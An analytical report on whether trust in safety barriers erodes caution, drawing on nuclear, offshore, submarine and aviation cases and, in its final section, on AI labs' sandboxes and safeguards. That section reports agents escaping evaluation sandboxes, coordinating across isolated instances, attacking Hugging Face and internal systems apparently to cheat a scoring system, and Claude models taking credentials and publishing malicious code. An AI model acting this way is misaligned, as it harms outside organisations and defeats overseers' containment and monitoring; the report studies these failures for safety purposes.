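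He doubts that wider margins are the answer, because people under pressure use them up, as drivers did with the extra margin from anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns push work back from the boundary only while they last. He would rather show people where the boundary is, and suggests that working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a large margin that nobody monitors.

### Three barriers, worked through

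Suppose a plant has three barriers, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The plant's safety depends on how well people maintain the barriers and whether a single cause can defeat all three.

| State of the barriers | Calculation | Chance that all three fail when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and independent | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Neglected but independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
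| Sound, but one cause defeats all three once in 1,000 demands | 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Neglected, with the same shared cause | 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.001) | About 1 in 500 |

Neglect that makes each of three barriers ten times more likely to fail makes the whole system a thousand times more likely to fail. Testing the barriers less often can be enough to cause this. If a barrier develops a hidden fault about once in ten years and staff test it every ten weeks, it will be out of order about 1 percent of the time. If they test it every two years, that rises to almost 10 percent. Rasmussen therefore thinks plants would gain more from finding hidden faults sooner than from having fewer of them.

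The plant's operators would probably not notice the change from its accident record, because a neglected plant that needs its barriers ten times a year still has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without all three failing together. They would notice if they checked each barrier every time it was needed, because they could expect about six individual failures in two years, compared with fewer than one at a well-kept plant.

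Neglect also leads analysts to underestimate risk when they use the usual method of multiplying average failure rates. If each barrier fails 1 percent of the time at nine plants in ten and 10 percent of the time at the tenth, which is neglected, the industry average is 1.9 percent. Multiplying that average across three barriers gives about a 7 in a million chance that all three fail. The true average is about 100 in a million, almost 15 times higher, because the weak barriers are all at the same plants. James Reason similarly argues that an organisation's culture is the one influence widespread enough to weaken every layer of protection at once.

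### How extra barriers can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. He identified three ways extra protection can backfire: common-cause failure, shirking and overcompensation.

An added component can fail in a way that disables all the others. Sagan's example, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes, is an aircraft on which 40 percent of engine failures disable all the other engines, for instance by causing a fire. Suppose each engine fails once in 1,000 flights. A plane with one engine would lose all power 1,000 times in a million flights. Two engines reduce this to about 800, but three raise it to about 1,200. Two engines so rarely fail separately on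 the same flight that a third adds little protection, but it does add another chance of fire.

Shirking happens when people do less because they expect others to catch what they miss. If one inspector finds 90 percent of faults, two inspectors working independently must each find at least 68 percent to match that together. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that shirking explains why more than 100 reviewers of NASA's Genesis spacecraft missed switches installed upside down, though he offers no direct evidence.

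Overcompensation is another name for risk compensation. Sagan cites research that found more child poisonings after the law required safety caps on aspirin bottles, because parents left the bottles out. He also interprets the Challenger launch as overcompensation, because managers dropped their doubts when a colleague reminded them of the backup O-ring. Norman adds that conscientious workers will bypass a safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door.

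Sagan's three mechanisms are reasons to check what an extra barrier does, but they don't show that extra barriers usually fail. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit, which Sagan had acknowledged. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security force and found support for only two of the three mechanisms. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Marais, Dulac and Leveson, 2004) goes further than Sagan. It ranks redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe, and recommends removing the hazard where possible.

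### Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979 began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but two closed valves blocked their water for eight minutes. Staff had probably left the valves closed after a test two days earlier. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed, concluded that the closed valves added to the confusion but made little difference to the damage.

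A relief valve that stuck open mattered far more, because it let cooling water escape for over two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The hot drain pipe should have alerted the operators, but it had been hot for weeks because of a small leak, and they had got used to it. A plant procedure required them to shut a second valve when the pipe became too hot, and they had not done so. They also cut back the emergency cooling that would have protected the core, because another gauge misled them.

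Kemeny's commission said that after years without evidence of harm to the public, "the belief that nuclear power plants are sufficiently safe grew into a conviction". It thought the industry and the NRC trusted equipment too much and paid too little attention to the people running it. They had also concentrated on large pipe breaks and neglected small leaks.

The commissioners wrote this after the accident, but earlier records show some of the same belief. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission told companies that their environmental reports need not discuss the most severe accidents, because these were so unlikely. Its own advisers had warned five years earlier that a molten core could break through containment. Walker traces similar confidence to the 1950s, when the safety record of the government's experimental reactors encouraged officials to think they could solve any safety problem.

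The operators' poor training and misleading instruments left them ignorant of what was happening, which explains much of what they did but less of what the industry did. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island in time. This fits Reason's account of weak feedback about safety, although a slow bureaucracy would have produced the same result without any overconfidence.

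The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *No Undue Risk* describes decades of compulsory improvements to American reactors, including 64 at one small Californian plant, Humboldt Bay, by 1976. The NRC required many more after Three Mile Island. But in 1986 the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Complacency on Nuclear Safety* complained that the lesson was fading. The NRC had rejected changes at Indian Point that would have halved the risk of a severe accident, and had made it harder for its own staff to demand improvements.

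The article estimated about a 45 percent chance that at least one of the country's 100 reactors would melt down over the next 20 years. None did. But if the estimate was right, there was about a 55 percent chance of no meltdown, so the lack of one is very weak evidence against it.

### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse had a much closer call in March 2002, when workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel found a hole in the steel beside it. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure water.

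Staff had seen boric acid on the vessel head for years. They believed most of it came from leaks higher up and would dry into harmless crystals on the hot metal. In 1988 the NRC had warned plants about boric acid corrosion, but managers repeatedly postponed cutting the openings that would have let workers clean and inspect the whole head. Rust clogged the filters on the plant's radiation monitors so fast that staff had to change them every day or two instead of about once a month. They kept replacing the filters without finding the source of the rust.

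The regulator also missed a chance to find the hole sooner. In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the staff had done this largely to save the company money.

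In *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems*, the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the NRC misapplied defence in depth at Davis-Besse by judging each known fault in isolation and tolerating it because either an accident was unlikely or a backup would probably cope. That reasoning works if only one barrier is faulty. After the shutdown, FirstEnergy reported that debris from a large leak might have blocked the water supply to the emergency cooling pumps. A burst lining would have both started the accident and created the debris. The NRC later estimated that the reactor had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before workers found the hole.

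Cost pressure is well documented in this case. After its own investigation, FirstEnergy blamed managers for focusing on production and doing only the minimum that regulations required. Overconfidence is harder to separate from dishonesty. In 2006 the company paid $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about past inspections. The regulator's confidence therefore rested partly on false information, and some people at the plant may have known they had no good reason to be confident.

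Ignorance is a weak explanation, because the rest of the industry had the same knowledge. The NRC made every similar American plant check its vessel head, and none found comparable damage. This also suggests that decay on this scale was unusual, even among plants under similar commercial pressure.

### Deepwater Horizon

Before the Macondo blowout in 2010, officials and oil companies expressed confidence in the safety of offshore drilling. BP's 2009 exploration plan described a spill as unlikely, and the federal regulator exempted the well from a detailed environmental review. On March 31, 2010, President Obama announced plans to open large new areas to offshore drilling, including parts of the Atlantic coast. On April 2, 18 days before the blowout, he said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills".

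President Obama gave the safety of offshore drilling as a reason to expand it, and his administration dropped the plans for the Atlantic and the eastern Gulf of Mexico in December 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill. This is good evidence that confidence in a technology's safety makes people more willing to expand its use. But Obama also wanted more domestic oil and Republican votes for a climate bill, so confidence was probably not the main motive.

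The Deepwater Horizon's crew had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. Executives from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were aboard on April 20, 2010, partly to congratulate them. But the record mostly measured how well the crew avoided falls and crushed fingers. James Reason had distinguished such individual accidents from organisational ones, which happen only when several layers of protection fail. A good record on individual accidents therefore gives little information about the risk of organisational ones.

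The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer was overdue for maintenance. Industry guidelines called for a complete overhaul every three to five years, but important parts had not been overhauled since 2000. Transocean said it monitored the equipment's condition instead. A full overhaul would have taken the rig out of service for about three months. In September 2009 a BP audit found 390 overdue maintenance jobs on the rig. Forensic engineers later concluded that the cutting blades failed mainly because the drill pipe had buckled and moved off centre, so an overhaul might not have stopped the spill.

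The presidential commission on the spill blamed management failures throughout the industry and a regulator without enough staff, money or expertise. It noted that many of the riskier decisions had saved time or money on a well that was weeks behind schedule. BP, for example, had sent home a contractor's crew who were ready to test the cement. But the commission's chief lawyer said he had found no case in which someone knowingly chose money over safety. Rasmussen's model predicts this, because each person saves a little without anyone seeing how the savings add up.

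The National Academies found that officials and industry leaders trusted the blowout preventer too much, and this finding is well supported because West's warnings about the blades had been available since 2002. The evidence that the crew were complacent is weaker. In a survey on Transocean rigs the month before the blowout, nearly half of the workers questioned thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting dangers. Investigators had to infer afterwards that the men who misread the pressure tests that evening were overconfident, and an honest mistake explains their conduct about as well.

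### Fukushima

Japanese critics used the term "safety myth" for the belief that the country's reactors could not have a severe accident. In its 2015 report on the Fukushima Daiichi accident, the IAEA similarly concluded that operators had assumed such an accident was unthinkable, and that neither regulators nor the government had challenged them.

In 1990, two decades before the Fukushima Daiichi accident, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission advised that designers need not plan for a long loss of all mains and backup power, because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the generators. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's power lines, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators and the switchboards that distributed their electricity. The backups stood low on the same site, so one wave could reach nearly all of them.

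In 2008, engineers at the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), used a government earthquake forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences assumed less than 6 metres, and its main buildings stood only 10 metres above the sea. Managers doubted the forecast and asked a civil engineering society to study it, but did not build a wall or make the generators watertight in the meantime. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator four days before a wave of about that height hit the plant.

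An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made. It blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulator more than sincere belief that the plant was safe. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Cost may also have mattered, because TEPCO was losing money after a 2007 earthquake shut its largest plant.

TEPCO's reform team offered another explanation in 2012, saying managers had feared that new safety measures would make local people think the existing plants were unsafe, and might lead to lawsuits or shutdowns. A company that has promised perfect safety can find it hard to make improvements without seeming to admit that the promise was false. By this account, some managers may not have believed the myth themselves, but the public's belief in it still discouraged precautions.

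Hindsight makes this case hard to judge. Seismologists disagreed about the forecast, and few expected an earthquake as large as the one that struck. Japanese courts acquitted TEPCO's former executives of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court made the last acquittals final in 2025. The judges doubted that the executives could have foreseen the danger clearly enough to have a duty to shut the plant. Less evidence would have been needed to justify protecting the generators, which would have been much cheaper than a shutdown.

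### What inquiries cannot see

These investigators all worked backwards from an accident or a near miss. They were almost bound to find neglected warnings, because most large organisations have some. Reason accepted that every system contains latent failures, but warned that his theory would be worth little if people could recognise these failures only after an accident.

Suppose a thorough investigation would find a known but uncorrected fault at 90 percent of plants that later have an accident and at 60 percent of those that never do. Finding such a fault would then raise the odds of an accident by only half. Investigators who visit only plants that had accidents can't tell whether the second figure is 60 percent or 6 percent, so they can't tell how much the fault raises the odds.

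Documents written before an accident avoid part of this problem because their writers did not know it would happen. But investigators still choose which ones to quote. Few people would remember Obama's remark about oil rigs if the Deepwater Horizon had finished its well safely, and politicians have surely said similar things about technologies that did not fail.

Comparing safe and unsafe organisations is a better test. Reason cites a 1983 study by Urban Kjellén that matched safe and unsafe companies on other characteristics. Senior managers' concern for safety distinguished them best, followed by how well they collected and used information about safety. This supports the idea that attention matters, but it does not show that confidence in a barrier makes attention fade. Regulators could test that by tracking overdue maintenance and failed barrier tests at many plants, including those that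 never have an accident, and checking whether these problems increase the longer a plant goes without an accident.

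## Where confidence did not weaken caution

A clean safety record may mean that an organisation kept up its precautions, or that it let them slip and has been lucky so far. Telling which requires examining the precautions as well as the accidents. The US Navy has done this with its submarines for more than 60 years, and its auditors once found complacency before it led to a sinking.

### The loss of the Thresher

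The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. In that account, a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture apparently froze in the air pipes and blocked them.

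The Navy had a warning from the Thresher's last shipyard visit, when inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of her roughly 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints. They could do the work only if it did not delay the ship. They found 14 percent of those joints substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in all, but she sailed anyway. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that investigators thought the Navy's risk management had not advanced as fast as its submarines.

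### What SUBSAFE certifies

The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, and within two months it set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE. The programme aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to get it back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Leveson thinks this narrow focus makes the extra rigour more acceptable to the people who have to apply it.

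Every structure and system that serves this purpose needs certification of its design, materials, fabrication and testing. Certifying officials accept only what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. They will not accept a weld without a record, however good it is. The Navy does not use estimated probabilities of failure in certification, because usually nobody can check them.

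A submarine's certification has to be maintained throughout its life. Whenever workers disturb a certified system, the people who authorise, perform and test the work must sign for it. The Navy also inspects critical parts at set intervals. It developed these inspections in 1969 so that the submarine USS Queenfish could operate for an extra year before its next overhaul. Confidence in the inspections now has a permission effect, because the Navy relies on them to let submarines keep diving to full depth, but only while the inspections continue.

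### Who can stop the work

SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices. A programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality. A separate technical authority sets the standards, and the manager can choose only designs it has approved. An independent safety office checks that both follow the rules. The manager presents the evidence for certification in front of the other two, and any of the three can halt the process until a problem is resolved, a power that the engineers who wanted to delay Challenger did not have.

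Auditors check the records and a sample of the installed equipment on each submarine. They also visit the shipyards, contractors and offices that do the work. A typical team has 20 to 30 members, about 80 percent of them from other SUBSAFE sites, so the auditors know the work and take ideas back to their own sites. They look for violations of written requirements and do not rate individual workers. Between audits, sites must report any significant problem to headquarters within 24 hours.

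### Complacency caught early

These arrangements did not prevent complacency. By 1984 the Navy had gone two decades without losing a certified submarine, and it ordered a review of the programme. Auditors found discrepancies, and several certified components failed. Sullivan told Congress that a group of senior specialists then concluded there was "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat firm requirements as goals.

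Until 1986 the auditors examined only individual submarines, and they tended to assume that after one audit the next would find no problems. The Navy responded by auditing every level of the organisation, including headquarters, every two years. Everyone who does SUBSAFE work at headquarters, from apprentices to admirals, attends annual training about the Thresher, which includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

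This is better evidence of complacency than most accident inquiries provide, because no sinking prompted the review. The Navy started it in 1984, two years before the Challenger disaster added urgency. The finding is still the Navy's judgement of itself rather than a measurement.

### How good is the record?

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963 by Sullivan's count and 15 by Leveson's, or about one every three years. In the 50 years after SUBSAFE began, the Navy lost no submarine certified under the program, according to Orzalli, a former chairman of its oversight committee.

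USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard, had no SUBSAFE certification. The Navy had postponed the submarine's SUBSAFE inspections to shorten an overhaul during the Cold War. The sinking is weak evidence of what happens without the programme, because the most likely cause was the explosion of one of the submarine's own torpedoes, which SUBSAFE does not cover.

The comparison with the years before 1963 somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. Leveson lists only three losses from the end of the Second World War to the Thresher, or about one every six years. At that rate, the Navy could have expected to lose about eight more submarines in the next 50 years, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 0.2 percent. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but better submarines and training may account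 for some of it.

The barriers were tested in 2005, when the submarine USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One sailor died and the bow was badly damaged, but the pressure hull held, the emergency system worked as intended, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

SUBSAFE's weakness is that it depends on honest records. Between 1985 and 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength test results for more than 240 batches of steel for submarine hulls before a colleague noticed altered records. No hull is known to have failed as a result.

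### Peer review at nuclear plants

American nuclear companies adopted a similar form of audit after Three Mile Island. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies, then gives the plant a rating that those companies' chief executives also see. Companies accept this scrutiny partly because a serious accident at one plant could shut down the whole industry. At the same time, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission extended its limited programme of resident inspectors to every commercial site and made it permanent.

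Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor each year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Peer review may have contributed, but plants were also getting new equipment, better training and stricter rules, so nobody can say how much it helped. INPO's visits failed to uncover the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

### Safer flights and more of them

Commercial aviation is the clearest example of an industry that grew quickly while becoming safer. Part of its safety practice dates from December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

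In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, arranged for NASA to run a confidential reporting system that opened in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. The FAA generally does not punish an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else saw.

In US aviation, accident investigation is separate from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board, fully independent since 1975, can recommend changes but cannot write rules or fine anyone, so it can criticise the FAA's decisions without having to defend regulatory decisions of its own.

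Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimate that the worldwide risk of death from air travel fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The number of passengers grew about fourteenfold between 1970 and 2019, so on these rough figures the growth in flying offset only part of the safety gain, and expected deaths fell by more than half.

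It is hard to know how much of this came from reporting and investigation, because jet engines also became more reliable and airlines installed devices that warn pilots about mountains and other aircraft. Reason (1997) notes that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best, although they flew similar planes. He attributes most of the gap to safety culture. But the worst airlines may also have had less money and weaker regulators, and because fatal accidents are rare, bad luck can make some airlines look worse than they are.

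### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

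Boeing relied on the pilots as a barrier. Its analysis assumed they would recognise and correct a false activation of MCAS within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, but still did not describe it in the pilots' manual.

Aviation's usual protections failed too. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had survived the same malfunction on the same plane with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Their report left out important details, and the plane flew again the next morning.

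The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond, but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

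Boeing's good record made it easier to trust the company with its own certification, but competition and cost were at least as important. Boeing badly wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in simulators, and Congress had encouraged delegation to speed up approvals. Regulators eventually grounded the 737 MAX, for 20 months in the United States. After a panel blew off one of the planes in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 a month until it raised the limit in October 2025.

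### High reliability and its critics

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study hazardous organisations that had fewer accidents than theory predicted. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (Bourrier, 2011) lists the original cases as air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and two aircraft carriers. The group later added the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

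The researchers concluded that such organisations treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to front-line work. Managers set the rules centrally, but people on the spot can take over in a crisis. Backup equipment and staff add further protection. SUBSAFE was not one of the Berkeley cases, but its staff speak of a "chronic uneasiness" that fits this description.

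The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a gloomier conclusion after Three Mile Island. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex, so that failures combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Complexity requires local decisions and tight coupling requires central control, and he thought no organisation could provide both for long. The Berkeley group answered that central rules and training can prepare people to make good decisions locally (Haavik, 2021, *Debates and politics in safety science*).

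Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons, turned the disagreement into a debate. The record looked excellent because no accident had ever set off a nuclear explosion, but Sagan found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators reported a missile heading for Florida because someone was running a test tape just as a satellite appeared. He also argued that organisations learn poorly from such events because people hide mistakes to protect themselves and their institutions.

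Critics also object that the Berkeley group chose its cases because they had succeeded. If failed organisations had the same habits, the habits cannot explain the success. Bourrier confirms that the choice was deliberate and that the group never meant to test a large sample. Perrow accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) questions whether these cases contradict Perrow. Air traffic controllers keep planes far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, so a mistake in one place seldom spreads. The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence, and few companies can put safety first so easily.

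La Porte, one of the Berkeley group's founders, replied that his work followed on from Perrow's and did not compete with it, though Perrow disagreed. The group's fieldwork avoids the hindsight that affects accident inquiries. Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow considers only one remedy, adding backups, although engineers can also simplify a system. His prediction is also hard to disprove, since an organisation without an accident may not have had one yet.

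The critics are right that the Berkeley cases cannot show which habits prevent accidents. But the cases do show that some organisations stay careful for a long time, so neglect is not inevitable. Comparisons within one industry would be more informative. Bourrier studied four nuclear plants and found that workers often departed from official procedures at some but rarely at others. She attributes the difference to how each plant organised its work. Four plants are too few to link those differences to accidents.

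### When a trusted barrier is safe to rely on

A trusted barrier seems most likely to let people work faster without becoming careless if they test it under realistic conditions, report its failures and give someone outside production the power to stop work. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

The evidence on testing is only illustrative. The Navy found its own complacency by auditing more widely, while Boeing assumed pilots would react faster than its test pilot had. Nobody has compared subsequent failures at similar organisations that test their barriers more or less severely.

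Kjellén's comparison of matched companies provides some support for reporting, but reports help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA already had access to data showing more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years.

The evidence for an independent power to stop work again consists of illustrative cases. SUBSAFE's success and the failure of delegated certification at Boeing both fit the idea. But SUBSAFE introduced separate authority, strict records and audits at about the same time, so we cannot tell from its record how much each contributed. Formal independence is also not enough. Four years before the Three Mile Island accident, Congress separated the nuclear regulator from the agency that promoted nuclear power.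 In 2001, that regulator drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse but never issued it.

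## AI laboratories: sandboxes, safeguards and the decision to go ahead

AI companies largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to train, test or release, and they rely on two kinds of containment. Sandboxes are meant to keep a model's actions away from outside systems during training and testing, and safeguards to limit what people can do with the model after release. In 2026 sandboxes failed at several companies. The companies' own reports describe what staff had believed about the sandboxes, which other protections were missing and how soon work resumed.

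### Why tests run without safeguards

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, such as a web browser. An agent's actions can do damage, so developers often run agents in sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. Companies use sandboxes for evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

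Released models have other protections. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, and they also add classifiers, separate programs that block prohibited requests and answers. Monitors may also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons through a problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, which predates the July 2026 incident, described the company's approach as defence in depth and listed access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing connections and monitoring.

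A company has to know how dangerous a model is before it can choose suitable safeguards. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, company policies therefore call for tests that bring out a model's full capabilities. A classifier that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack, so testers switch it off. During the test, the sandbox has to make up for the missing safeguards.

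### Safeguards as permission to release

Under these policies, a company tests whether a model could cause severe harm, for example by attacking well-defended computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. If so, the company must strengthen its safeguards before going ahead. METR found that early policies also set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. The permission effect is therefore part of the procedure, because the company justifies releasing a more dangerous model by its adequate safeguards.

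The companies also appoint most of the people who give this permission. In 2025 Anthropic's policy referred high-risk cases to its board and a trust that helps oversee the company, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Google DeepMind used internal safety councils, and OpenAI had an advisory group that reported to its leadership and a board committee, but none of these bodies was an outside regulator.

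In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is better evidence of rivalry than of confidence in containment, since it lets the company continue even when it doubts its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out public goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy.

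Confidence in safeguards contributed more directly to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that it was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI first gave it to a limited set of organisations and promised paying ChatGPT users access within days. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking capabilities. These restrictions let OpenAI sell a very large number of people a model it had placed in its highest risk category.

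Two weeks before the release, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets the rules for such decisions. The new rules may be stricter, but the company was writing them while preparing a product they would cover. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models and only some internal use, although the company's most serious known failure involved a model it never planned to release.

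### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Some of the agents escaped their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An internal research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and broke into OpenAI's internal systems.

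Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it.

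OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and at that scale even a very good sandbox may fail somewhere. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be about 86 percent. The agents could also share what they found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. It had not applied the safeguards from its public products to these evaluations or run its chain-of-thought monitors on them, although the monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated monitoring on work that could combine advanced models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. Staff who believed a test was isolated would have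 had less reason to monitor it, though OpenAI does not say that this was why the monitors were not running.

The missing protections might have made a large difference. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. If that estimate is right, a sandbox would have to be 100 times as reliable to make up for not having those protections. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That claim may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

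There had been several warnings:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.
- **July 5:** After heavy agent activity crashed a shared service, the security team opened an incident, fixed some weaknesses and let the evaluations resume. The leaders of this response did not know the significance of what the other team had seen.
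- **July 16:** Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.
- **July 19–20:** Another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the attack.

OpenAI therefore took eight weeks from the first unauthorised internet access, on May 26, to understand how serious the problem was. METR's investigation doesn't independently confirm what staff believed during that time, because it didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. But OpenAI had little reason to say it had missed warnings if it hadn't.

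### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, including six in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, the models took one organisation's login credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems.

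A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the tests, had left the models with internet access. Both companies believed there was no access, and Anthropic had told the models so. The earliest incident was in April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed it either.

The testers ran the evaluation without Anthropic's usual classifiers and monitoring, which the company says would have blocked the attacks. Anthropic explained that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", but this evaluation was not.

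Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, which made such rare events easy to miss. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample would have needed about 15,000 runs to have a 50 percent chance.

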